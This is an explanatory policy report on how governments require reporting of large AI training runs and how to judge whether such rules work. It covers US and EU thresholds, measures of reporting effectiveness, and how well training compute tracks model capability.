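# Evaluating Compute-Reporting Requirements for AI Training Runs

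## What compute-reporting rules require and what they are for

A compute-reporting rule is a legal duty to tell a government about AI training runs that use more than a fixed amount of computing, called the compute threshold, or about computing clusters that could carry out such runs. The United States introduced such a duty by executive order in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union has one in force. These rules give officials information but don't prevent anything by themselves, so their value depends on whether officials receive the right information and what they can do with it.

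### Training runs, clusters and rented computing

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During a training run, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and a program gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. A run usually has a long first stage on broad data (pre-training) and shorter later stages (fine-tuning), where the developer may, for example, reward the model for answers that people prefer.

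Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both requires about four times as much. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large body of training data. The main legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which are 100 and 1,000 times that amount.

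A cluster is a set of machines with specialised chips, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one run together. Its capacity is measured in operations per second, while a run's compute is the total number of operations. American officials set their cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second. With every chip at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 10^25 in about 28 hours. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum.

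A developer may rent computing from a cloud provider whose data centres are in another country. Both may therefore know about a training run. The developer knows what the model is meant to do, and the provider knows who is paying and how much hardware is in use. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on cross-border rental. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rule addresses a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

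### Why governments chose compute as the trigger

Governments would like to know whether a model can do serious harm, but that is difficult to write into a legal definition. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model "general-purpose", so it used training compute, which combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and kept the option of changing the approach. Whether the thresholds are set at the right level is contested.

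Compute can also be estimated before there is a model to test, because a developer has to reserve the hardware for a large run in advance. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute up front.

A compute threshold also spares most start-ups and university groups without a separate exemption, because few organisations can afford to train a model at the 10^25 threshold. A European Commission question-and-answer page puts the cost in the tens of millions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, made the same point about its own higher threshold in the Federal Register (2024). It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds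 for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

### Who must report what, and when

The most important legal texts here are Executive Order 14110, the rule BIS proposed to carry it out, and Articles 51 to 53 of the AI Act.

| | Order 14110 (US, 2023) | BIS proposal (US, 2024) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP |
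| Threshold for clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second | None |
| Who reports | Developers and cluster owners; cloud providers, under rules to follow | US persons who train models or hold clusters | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | BIS | European Commission |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months | Within two weeks |
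| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Proposed September 2024 | In force |

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected them against attack. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense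 Production Act of 1950, which lets the President gather information about industries on which national defence depends.

The order also covered cloud providers, under a different legal authority. Citing a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for such activity. The reports would name the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to give the same information to the US provider, which would forward it to Commerce. The government could therefore learn about foreign developers that had no reporting duty of their own.

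BIS published its proposed rule in September 2024, after a mandatory survey of developers that January. Under the procedure in the Federal Register notice, a company first emails BIS on a fixed quarterly date (15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January) to say that it is carrying out a run or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or plans to within six months. BIS then sends questions, which must cover the subjects in Biden's order but may go beyond them. The first email reveals little more than that a run or acquisition is under way or planned, so most of what officials would learn depends on what they ask. The company has 30 days to answer, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company whose large projects have ended must keep confirming this for seven quarters before it can stop reporting.

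The proposal differs from the order in what must be reported. The order's interim criteria referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to report plans. BIS applied the duty to training runs, whether under way or planned. Read literally, its phrase "any AI model training run" would also cover a sufficiently large weather model, although the follow-up questions mostly concern dual-use models. BIS also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. An owner therefore probably could not avoid reporting by spreading the machines across neighbouring buildings if the links between them were fast enough. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, which have a lower threshold.

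The proposed reporting duty would apply to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training in China would not have to report to BIS. Cloud providers would have to report as holders of clusters, but the proposal would not require them to report what their customers are training.

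President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before BIS had made its proposal final. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not obviously the power to do so, since BIS had drawn its authority under the Defense Production Act from an older order, number 13603. According to Defense One (2026), Trump's Order 14409, of June 2026, encourages developers of the most advanced models to voluntarily give the government access 30 days before public release, and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The government would get that access once a model was finished or nearly finished, whereas BIS would have been notified while the training run was planned or under way.

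European law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it classifies a model with such capabilities as one "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The notice must contain the information needed to show that the condition is met. In practice, that includes the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

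A provider may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which lets it catch models the threshold misses. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The United States would have kept company submissions confidential, because the Defense Production Act bars their publication unless the President finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

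Article 53 is closer to record-keeping than to reporting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the computational resources and energy used in training, and give it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models). This duty starts at a much lower level of compute, since the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless the model has systemic risk. In effect, the Commission is told automatically about only the largest models and has to request information about the rest.

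The AI Act covers any provider that makes a general-purpose model available in the Union, wherever the provider is based or the model was trained. The European Commission also counts internal use if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The rules do not cover a specialised weather model, however much compute it uses, and may not cover a model that its developer uses only for research before any release. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

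### Laws that use compute only to decide who is covered

Several newer American laws and bills use the figure 10^26 to determine which companies have duties other than reporting compute.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the best-known case. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers do not have to file anything just because a run has started or crossed the threshold.

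The evidence is less direct for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups both with SB 53 as closely related statutes. It describes the state duties that the federal bill would displace as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, and does not mention notices of training runs. This suggests that neither state requires a filing for each run, but a summary of a different bill is weak evidence, and confirming the point would require checking the statutes themselves.

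The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, follows the same pattern. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The extent of a developer's duties then depends on its revenue and AI spending. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Commerce would then know who the large developers are, but the summary mentions no requirement to notify it when one of them begins a training run. This is a little odd, because the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to learn of the danger from incident reports, the developer's risk reports or the independent organisations that assess the very largest developers.

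The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking it and might advance it without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text had not appeared by the end of that month.

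### What governments want the reports for

BIS gave national defence planning as its main reason for the reporting requirement. In the Federal Register notice, it argued that the defence industry will need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive, so the government must know how many US companies are building them, how reliable the models are and how well their makers protect them. It also said the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate development. These reasons fit the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence. An agency relying on that act had good reason to put its case in those terms, so it is hard to tell from the notice how much safety influenced the officials' own thinking.

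A second aim was to identify who is able to train large models. Reporting clusters, with their locations and capacity, separately from runs serves this aim because a cluster shows what its holder could do, even if the holder has announced no model. The European rule has no comparable requirement, so a company could assemble an enormous cluster in Europe without having to notify the Commission under Articles 51 to 53 until it had, or knew it would have, a model over the threshold.

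The American plans show the early-warning purpose most clearly. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, spoke of "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", and the six-month look-ahead would have served that purpose. BIS also wanted the results of tests of whether models could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate themselves, so that the government could prepare for adversaries who might steal or misuse a model. Officials could learn from a compute forecast that a large model was coming, but they would learn what it could do only from the later test results.

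In the EU, the notice serves mainly to select models for closer scrutiny. Once a model is classified, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Most of these duties follow from the model's legal status, not from an official's judgment of the notice, so the notice can be useful even if the office has little time to study it. The BIS proposal had no such mechanism, so a report that nobody in the bureau read would not have changed the company's behavior.

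The cloud provisions of Order 14110 had an even narrower purpose, to find foreign users of American computing who might use a trained model for cyberattacks. For that purpose, the customer's identity matters more than an exact count of operations, and the cloud provider is best placed to identify the customer.

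## Criteria for judging whether reporting works

A report can serve these aims only if the law covers the run, the developer files, the compute figure is roughly correct, and the report arrives while officials can still act on it. Someone then has to read it and make a different decision because of it. A rule can fail at any of these points and still work at the others, so it makes sense to judge them separately.

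### What official guidance asks for

Governments have general methods for judging whether regulation works, but many rarely use them. The OECD (2021) found that fewer than a quarter of its members, which are mostly wealthy democracies, systematically assess whether rules have worked as intended. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation* lists four questions for such a review: whether there is still a valid reason to regulate, whether the regulation achieves its objectives, whether it causes unnecessary costs, and whether another instrument would work better. In its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines, the European Commission tells evaluators to set out what officials expected a measure to achieve and why, then compare this with what happened.

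American law has a test that fits reporting rules more closely. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before they put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The test is "practical utility", which the governing regulation, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), defines as "the actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness of information", taking into account the information's accuracy and whether the agency can process it in time. OMB also considers whether the agency can demonstrate "actual timely use". BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. Even if fewer than ten had, BIS would probably still have needed approval, because a reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability counts as reaching ten people whatever the real figure.

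The standard advice on when to evaluate a rule fits AI less well. The European Commission recommends waiting for at least three years of reasonably full data. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs would use 64 times as much compute after three years, and a threshold that seemed right at the start might cover a quite different set of models. The OECD recommends deciding, when a rule is made, what data its review will need, and writing the review into the law if the rule is novel or its effectiveness is uncertain. Both recommendations apply to compute reporting, since nobody can easily reconstruct later when an official opened a report or what the agency already knew that day.

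### The chain and its measures

The table lists the steps from a training run to a decision, with a measure for each. A covered run is one that the rule requires a developer to report.

| Link | Measure | Formula | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule reaches the right runs | Coverage | Reported runs the regulator needed to know about ÷ all runs it needed to know about | Nobody has a full list; developers, cloud providers and model testers each hold part |
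| | Precision | Reported runs the regulator needed to know about ÷ all reported runs | Regulator's files; results of later model tests |
| The developer files | Filing rate | Covered runs reported ÷ all covered runs | Developers; cloud providers |
| The figure is accurate | Compute ratio | Reported FLOP ÷ true FLOP | Developers' training logs; cloud providers' usage records |
| The report arrives in time | Lead time | Last date on which the regulator could act − date of arrival | Regulator's receipts; developers' schedules |
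| An official uses it | Use rate | Reports that led to a recorded action ÷ reports received | Regulator's case log |
| A decision changes | Changed decisions | Decisions that would have differed without the report ÷ decisions that drew on one | Case log, plus a judgment about what would have happened |
| All of them | Cost per useful report | Total cost to companies and regulator ÷ useful reports | Companies' time records; regulator's budget |

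Coverage is the hardest criterion to measure, because it requires a list of runs worth knowing about that does not depend on the reporting threshold. If a regulator defines those runs as the ones above 10^26 operations, coverage is the same as the filing rate. A better list might include every model that later tests showed could help with a serious cyberattack, regardless of its training compute. Coverage therefore has to be judged partly in hindsight.

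The threshold will inevitably capture some harmless training runs and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler point out that compute correlates with a model's error rate in training, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" and that crude measures should trigger light, provisional requirements. On this view, low precision is acceptable in a rule that only requires reporting, because officials can quickly set aside a harmless run, while missing a dangerous one may lead to serious harm. It is less acceptable in the EU, where crossing the threshold also brings duties to evaluate and secure the model.

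The compute ratio is 1 when a report is exactly right, but how much an error matters depends on how close the run is to the threshold. A developer who underestimates by 20% would report a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25, which doesn't change its classification under the AI Act. The same error turns 1.2 × 10^25 into 9.6 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold, so the developer files no report. An evaluator who checks only the reports on file would miss that error. Averages can also hide errors, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1. The share of reports that fall within a stated tolerance, such as 25% either way, is a safer measure.

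The evaluator also has to define "true" compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring it. Estimates typically count only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act also counts compute used for activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

Lead time depends on the action officials want to take. If they want a developer to tighten security before training, they have until the run starts. If they want to warn the owners of vulnerable software, they probably have until the model's release. A report arrives in time only if its lead time is longer than officials need to read it and respond.

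Under the BIS proposal, a small difference in when a company settles its plans can greatly change how much warning BIS gets before a training run. Suppose a company intended to start a run on 1 August. If it settled the plan on 10 April, its 15 April notice would give BIS 108 days' warning. If it settled the plan on 20 April, it could wait until the 15 July notice, which would give BIS only 17 days. The company would then have 30 days to answer any questions from BIS, so even if BIS sent them immediately, the deadline would fall after training had begun.

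The use rate should count a reasoned decision to do nothing as a "recorded action", because a report that correctly reassures officials is useful. An agency could inflate the rate by replying to every report with a form letter, which is one reason to measure changed decisions as well.

Under the eCFR, the burden of reporting includes the time, effort and money people spend producing, keeping and sending the information. It excludes what they would have spent anyway in the normal course of business, if the agency can show that the activity is usual and customary. Heim and Koessler argue that developers already have strong reasons to estimate compute in advance when they plan budgets. The estimate may therefore add almost no burden, and most of the burden would come from answering follow-up questions. The OECD would also include the cost of collecting data and of any later review.

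### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a rule covers 100 training runs in a year. Developers report 90% of them, 80% of those reports are accurate, 50% of the accurate ones arrive in time, and officials use 30% of those. The share of covered runs that produce a useful report is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 11%.

Each percentage applies only to the runs that passed the previous link, so the percentages can be multiplied even if the failures are related. The 30% is therefore a share of accurate and timely reports. As a share of all 90 reports received, the use rate would be 12%.

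| Link | Share that passes | Runs left out of 100 | Useful reports if this share rose by 10 points | Useful reports if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 90% | 90 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Accurate | 80% | 72 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| In time | 50% | 36 | 13.0 | 21.6 |
| Used | 30% | 10.8 | 14.4 | 36.0 |

Other things being equal, a regulator should first try to increase the share of reports that are used, because ten percentage points add a third to a share of 30% but only a ninth to a share of 90%. If everyone required to file did so, the regulator would get only about one more useful report a year, so putting all its effort into catching the last few non-filers would gain it little by this measure.

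Some improvements may cost more than others, however. Moving a deadline might cost an agency almost nothing, while hiring engineers who can interpret the reports is expensive. Suppose the scheme costs companies and the regulator a total of $2 million a year, or about $185,000 per useful report. If another $500,000 spent on staff doubled the share of reports used from 30% to 60%, the cost per useful report would fall to about $116,000.

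The shares can also affect one another. If the office has enough staff to use only 11 reports a year, doubling the number filed on time will leave the number used at 11, and the share used will fall from 30% to about 15%. But if officials are ignoring reports because so many have been late or wrong, better filing would also lead them to use more. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the percentages alone, and would have to ask why particular reports went unread.

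### Why compliance rates mislead

In the example, developers comply 90% of the time, but the regulator could still miss nearly half of the runs it needs to know about. Suppose there were 50 such runs and only 30 were among the 100 covered runs, because the other 20 fell below the threshold or outside the country's jurisdiction. If developers reported 90% of the 30, the regulator would hear about 27 of the 50. Coverage would be 54% and precision 30% (27 of 90 reports). If the other shares stayed the same, only about three of the 50 runs would lead to a useful report.

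To calculate a compliance rate, a regulator needs to know how many training runs should have been reported. It usually can't know this, because it can count the reports it receives but not the runs that developers concealed. If it divides by the runs it knows about, the rate will move towards 100%, and the rule will look more effective as developers get better at concealment.

A government could also improve its compliance rate without learning anything more, by raising the threshold until it covered only a few large, well-advised companies. With so few covered, the one that fails to report may be the most important. A high compliance rate can also hide the limits of a government's jurisdiction. Every covered company could have complied with the BIS proposal while the government learned nothing about Chinese companies' runs in China.

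### Different aims need different criteria

Coverage of clusters and their owners matters most if the purpose is to map national computing capacity, which BIS wanted for defence planning. Late reports are tolerable because a large cluster takes a long time to build and stays in use for years. The use rate is a poor measure here, since officials might use all the reports in one annual assessment without acting on any single one.

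For early warning, lead time matters more than precision, so a compute ratio of 0.7 or 1.4 may be good enough. A rough forecast in May that a company will start a run of about 10^26 operations in August can be very useful, while an exact figure that arrives after the model's release is nearly worthless for this purpose.

The EU uses the notice mainly to select models for closer scrutiny. This requires accuracy near the threshold, because a provider's duties depend on which side of it the model falls. The use rate matters less, since most of those duties apply automatically. When the purpose is to find foreign customers who might misuse American computing, a report fails if it names a shell company as the customer, even if its compute figure is perfect.

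Reporting may also work without any action by officials. Heim and Koessler argue that a second function of thresholds is to make companies invest in understanding the risks of their own models. Order 14110 did not require companies to red-team their models, but it did require them to share any results, and Heim and Koessler believe that this pushed companies to test so as not to appear irresponsible. If so, a report could do some good even if nobody read it, and the chain above would understate the rule's value. Heim and Koessler did not measure this effect. To check it, an evaluator would have to find out whether companies tested earlier or more thoroughly than before the rule.

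### What the regulator would have known anyway

A report adds little if officials already knew about the run from a newspaper. Evaluators should therefore compare what a regulator knows with the rule to what it would have known without it, from press reports, company publications and independent databases. They call the scenario without the rule the counterfactual. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* describes building a credible one as the most demanding part of reviewing a rule after the fact.

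American agencies have often done a poor job of describing what would probably happen without federal action, even when forecasting the effects of new rules. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on this description. The average score was 2.4 out of 5, and 19 rules scored zero or one. The grading drew partly on Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis. OMB revised that guidance in 2023 but returned to the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

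There is some evidence of what outsiders could learn about training compute unaided. Heim and Koessler reported that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially been reported as above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated that others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were also above that level, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. A regulator with no legal powers could therefore have listed several of the relevant models, mostly from estimates.

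A reporting rule would have replaced those estimates with the developers' own figures and might have revealed the few missing models. But these models were already available to users, so the public sources would have given little early warning. Reporting probably adds only modestly to a list of released models and much more to knowledge of planned runs.

The gain can be expressed as added coverage:

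added coverage = coverage from reports and public sources together − coverage from public sources alone.

In the invented example, reports revealed 27 of the 50 runs that mattered. Suppose public sources revealed 30, including 20 of the same runs. The rule then adds seven runs, or 14 percentage points, far less than its headline coverage of 54%. The 20 overlapping reports may still be useful if they arrived earlier or were more accurate than the public sources, so an evaluator should compare the dates and figures in both, as well as which runs they named.

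This baseline will change over time. The European Commission recommends a "dynamic baseline" that changes with other policies and expected events. Companies may publish less about their models for competitive reasons, which would make mandatory reports more valuable. State laws such as California's, or voluntary early access under Trump's 2026 order, may give officials some of the same information, which would make the reports less valuable. The rule itself could distort the comparison if companies stopped publishing figures once they had to submit them confidentially.

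Officials' memories are a poor guide to what they would have known without a report, because they may sincerely believe they learned something from it when they had read it elsewhere. They also have an interest in the scheme's success. Officials could reduce the problem by writing down what they know before they open each batch of reports. The OECD advises that enforcement bodies should not normally conduct reviews themselves, though reviewers should consult them closely. An outside reviewer of compute reporting would need access to confidential filings and the agency's case log, since much of the evidence exists nowhere else.

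### Rare disasters

Evaluators generally prefer to measure the problem a rule was meant to solve, but critics can fairly object that this is impossible when the problem is a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year and a reporting rule halved it, which would be a major achievement. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the rule and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the rule had worked, and even a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that it had not.

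The usual reply is to test the steps between the reporting requirement and its intended outcome. Within a year or two, an evaluator can check whether developers filed reports, whether their figures matched cloud providers' records, and whether anyone opened the reports. The evaluator can also observe some more immediate outcomes. For example, if tests show that a model can help someone build a weapon, the evaluator can check whether officials heard of the training run before the model's release, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

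This reply is convincing for detecting failure. If officials never read the reports, the reports cannot be reducing risk through official decisions, and evaluators can establish that without a catastrophe. The reply is weaker for showing success, because officials could receive every report on time, order further tests and still lack the legal power or technical knowledge to prevent the harm. Good results on every link would show that the rule could reduce risk, but whether the reduction is worth the cost would still depend on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is and how much officials could do about it.

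## Which training runs the threshold catches

A reporting rule has good coverage only if the training runs above its threshold include those that produce the most capable models. Whether they do depends on how closely training compute tracks capability. Compute still tracks capability, but less closely than when the EU and the United States chose their thresholds.

### Why compute predicts capability

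In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Its error at this task, called the loss, falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger runs reach a lower loss. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

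Officials care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the evidence that compute predicts a model's abilities is weaker. According to Erben and colleagues, compute gives some guide to a model's average score across many tests but does not reliably predict its score on any single task. An official can therefore learn a good deal from compute about which models are broadly the most advanced, but much less about whether a model has a particular ability, such as helping with biological weapons.

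Developers also have reasons to keep using a lot of compute. When algorithms have improved, companies have tended to train larger models instead of spending less. The later stages of training seem to work well only on a model that has already had extensive pre-training. A company that cut its compute to avoid reporting would therefore usually end up with a worse model, which is why Heim and Koessler consider the measure fairly hard to evade.

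### What weakens the link

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate), then in three years a developer could use 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. Nobody knows the true rate at the largest scales, because measuring it would require prohibitively expensive experiments. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually, but Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

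A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using about 3% of the larger model's training compute. A related method is to train on text written by another model. A regulator that counts only the smaller model's own run misses most of the computing behind the result.

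The third change is heavier training after the first phase. Developers now give models "reasoning training", which rewards them for working through a problem to a correct answer. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably made by giving GPT-4o this extra training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the added training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. However, part of the gain came from letting o1 work for longer on each answer.

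In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the later training stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about four to seven months. Such growth can't last long, but it makes a rule that ignores the later stages hard to defend.

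Finally, a model's abilities depend on how much computing it uses when it answers. A user can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the basic point is sound. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts the computing a model uses to answer. Giving a model tools, such as a web browser, can also improve its results without further training.

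A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. But no threshold on training compute can account for the compute a model uses when answering, because the same model may be mediocre or highly capable depending on how much compute its user gives it.

The link between compute and capability already shows signs of weakening among the largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Compute would be a poor way to rank these models, but a regulator could still have used it to identify Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 as worth examining, since Epoch AI's estimates put both far above 10^25.

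### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, she said they ignore gains made while a model is generating answers and assume a stable relationship between compute and capability, which the evidence does not support. She also denied that risk rises steadily with compute. Heim and Koessler report that she expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

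Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real problems but had misunderstood what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. A threshold used only as a first filter doesn't need to measure risk precisely. Test results and numbers of users are better indicators of risk, but officials can't get either until the model exists, so Heim and Koessler would add them later.

In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than all models above a fixed level of capability. Compute then only has to separate models of the same period, and a better algorithm that spreads to all the leading companies will not change their ranking much.

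This answers the objection that the threshold will become obsolete, but it answers less well the objections about computing at the time of use and about small models distilled from large ones. For those, the study relies on the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. Somebody would have to notice the model first, probably after its release, so the Commission would lose the early warning.

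Erben and colleagues also write that compute thresholds would fail entirely if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones with later training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. That seems a little too confident, given how much OpenAI gained from a small amount of extra training on o1, but the largest training runs were still growing, which is the main evidence for their view.

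Hooker's critique is stronger against a law that imposes expensive duties on every model above a compute threshold than against one that requires only a short notice. Her objection that a threshold misses some models applies to both.

An expert working group advising California took a compatible view in 2025, recommending a trigger that fits the purpose of the law. Revenue or staff numbers would suit a law meant to spare start-ups, test results would suit one aimed at dangerous capabilities, and user numbers would suit one concerned with wide dependence on a model. The group also asked when each quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing and less well on the other two. The group thought no single measure would be adequate for every purpose.

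In its comments on the group's draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, said that any threshold would become too broad, too narrow or both, so the law would need a way to update it. It said legislators would probably leave out an update process unless someone championed it. California then adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53.

### Which models fall on each side

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The table shows some of them, along with two models that probably fall below that threshold. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its research, which as of September 2026 still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

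| Model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
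| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Borderline | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | No figure | Probably | Unknown |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | No figure | Probably not | No |

The EU's threshold catches nearly all the best-known large models of 2023 to 2025, and some that few people would regard as dangerous. Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes one from the oil company Aramco and several that newer systems had overtaken by 2025. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed GPT-4, GPT-4o and probably GPT-4.5. Of the 25 listed models with numerical compute estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed it.

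Both thresholds probably miss OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini. DeepSeek's R1 is also absent from Epoch AI's list of 33 models. Compute can be expected to understate what these models can do, because much of their ability comes from later training and from reasoning at the time of use.

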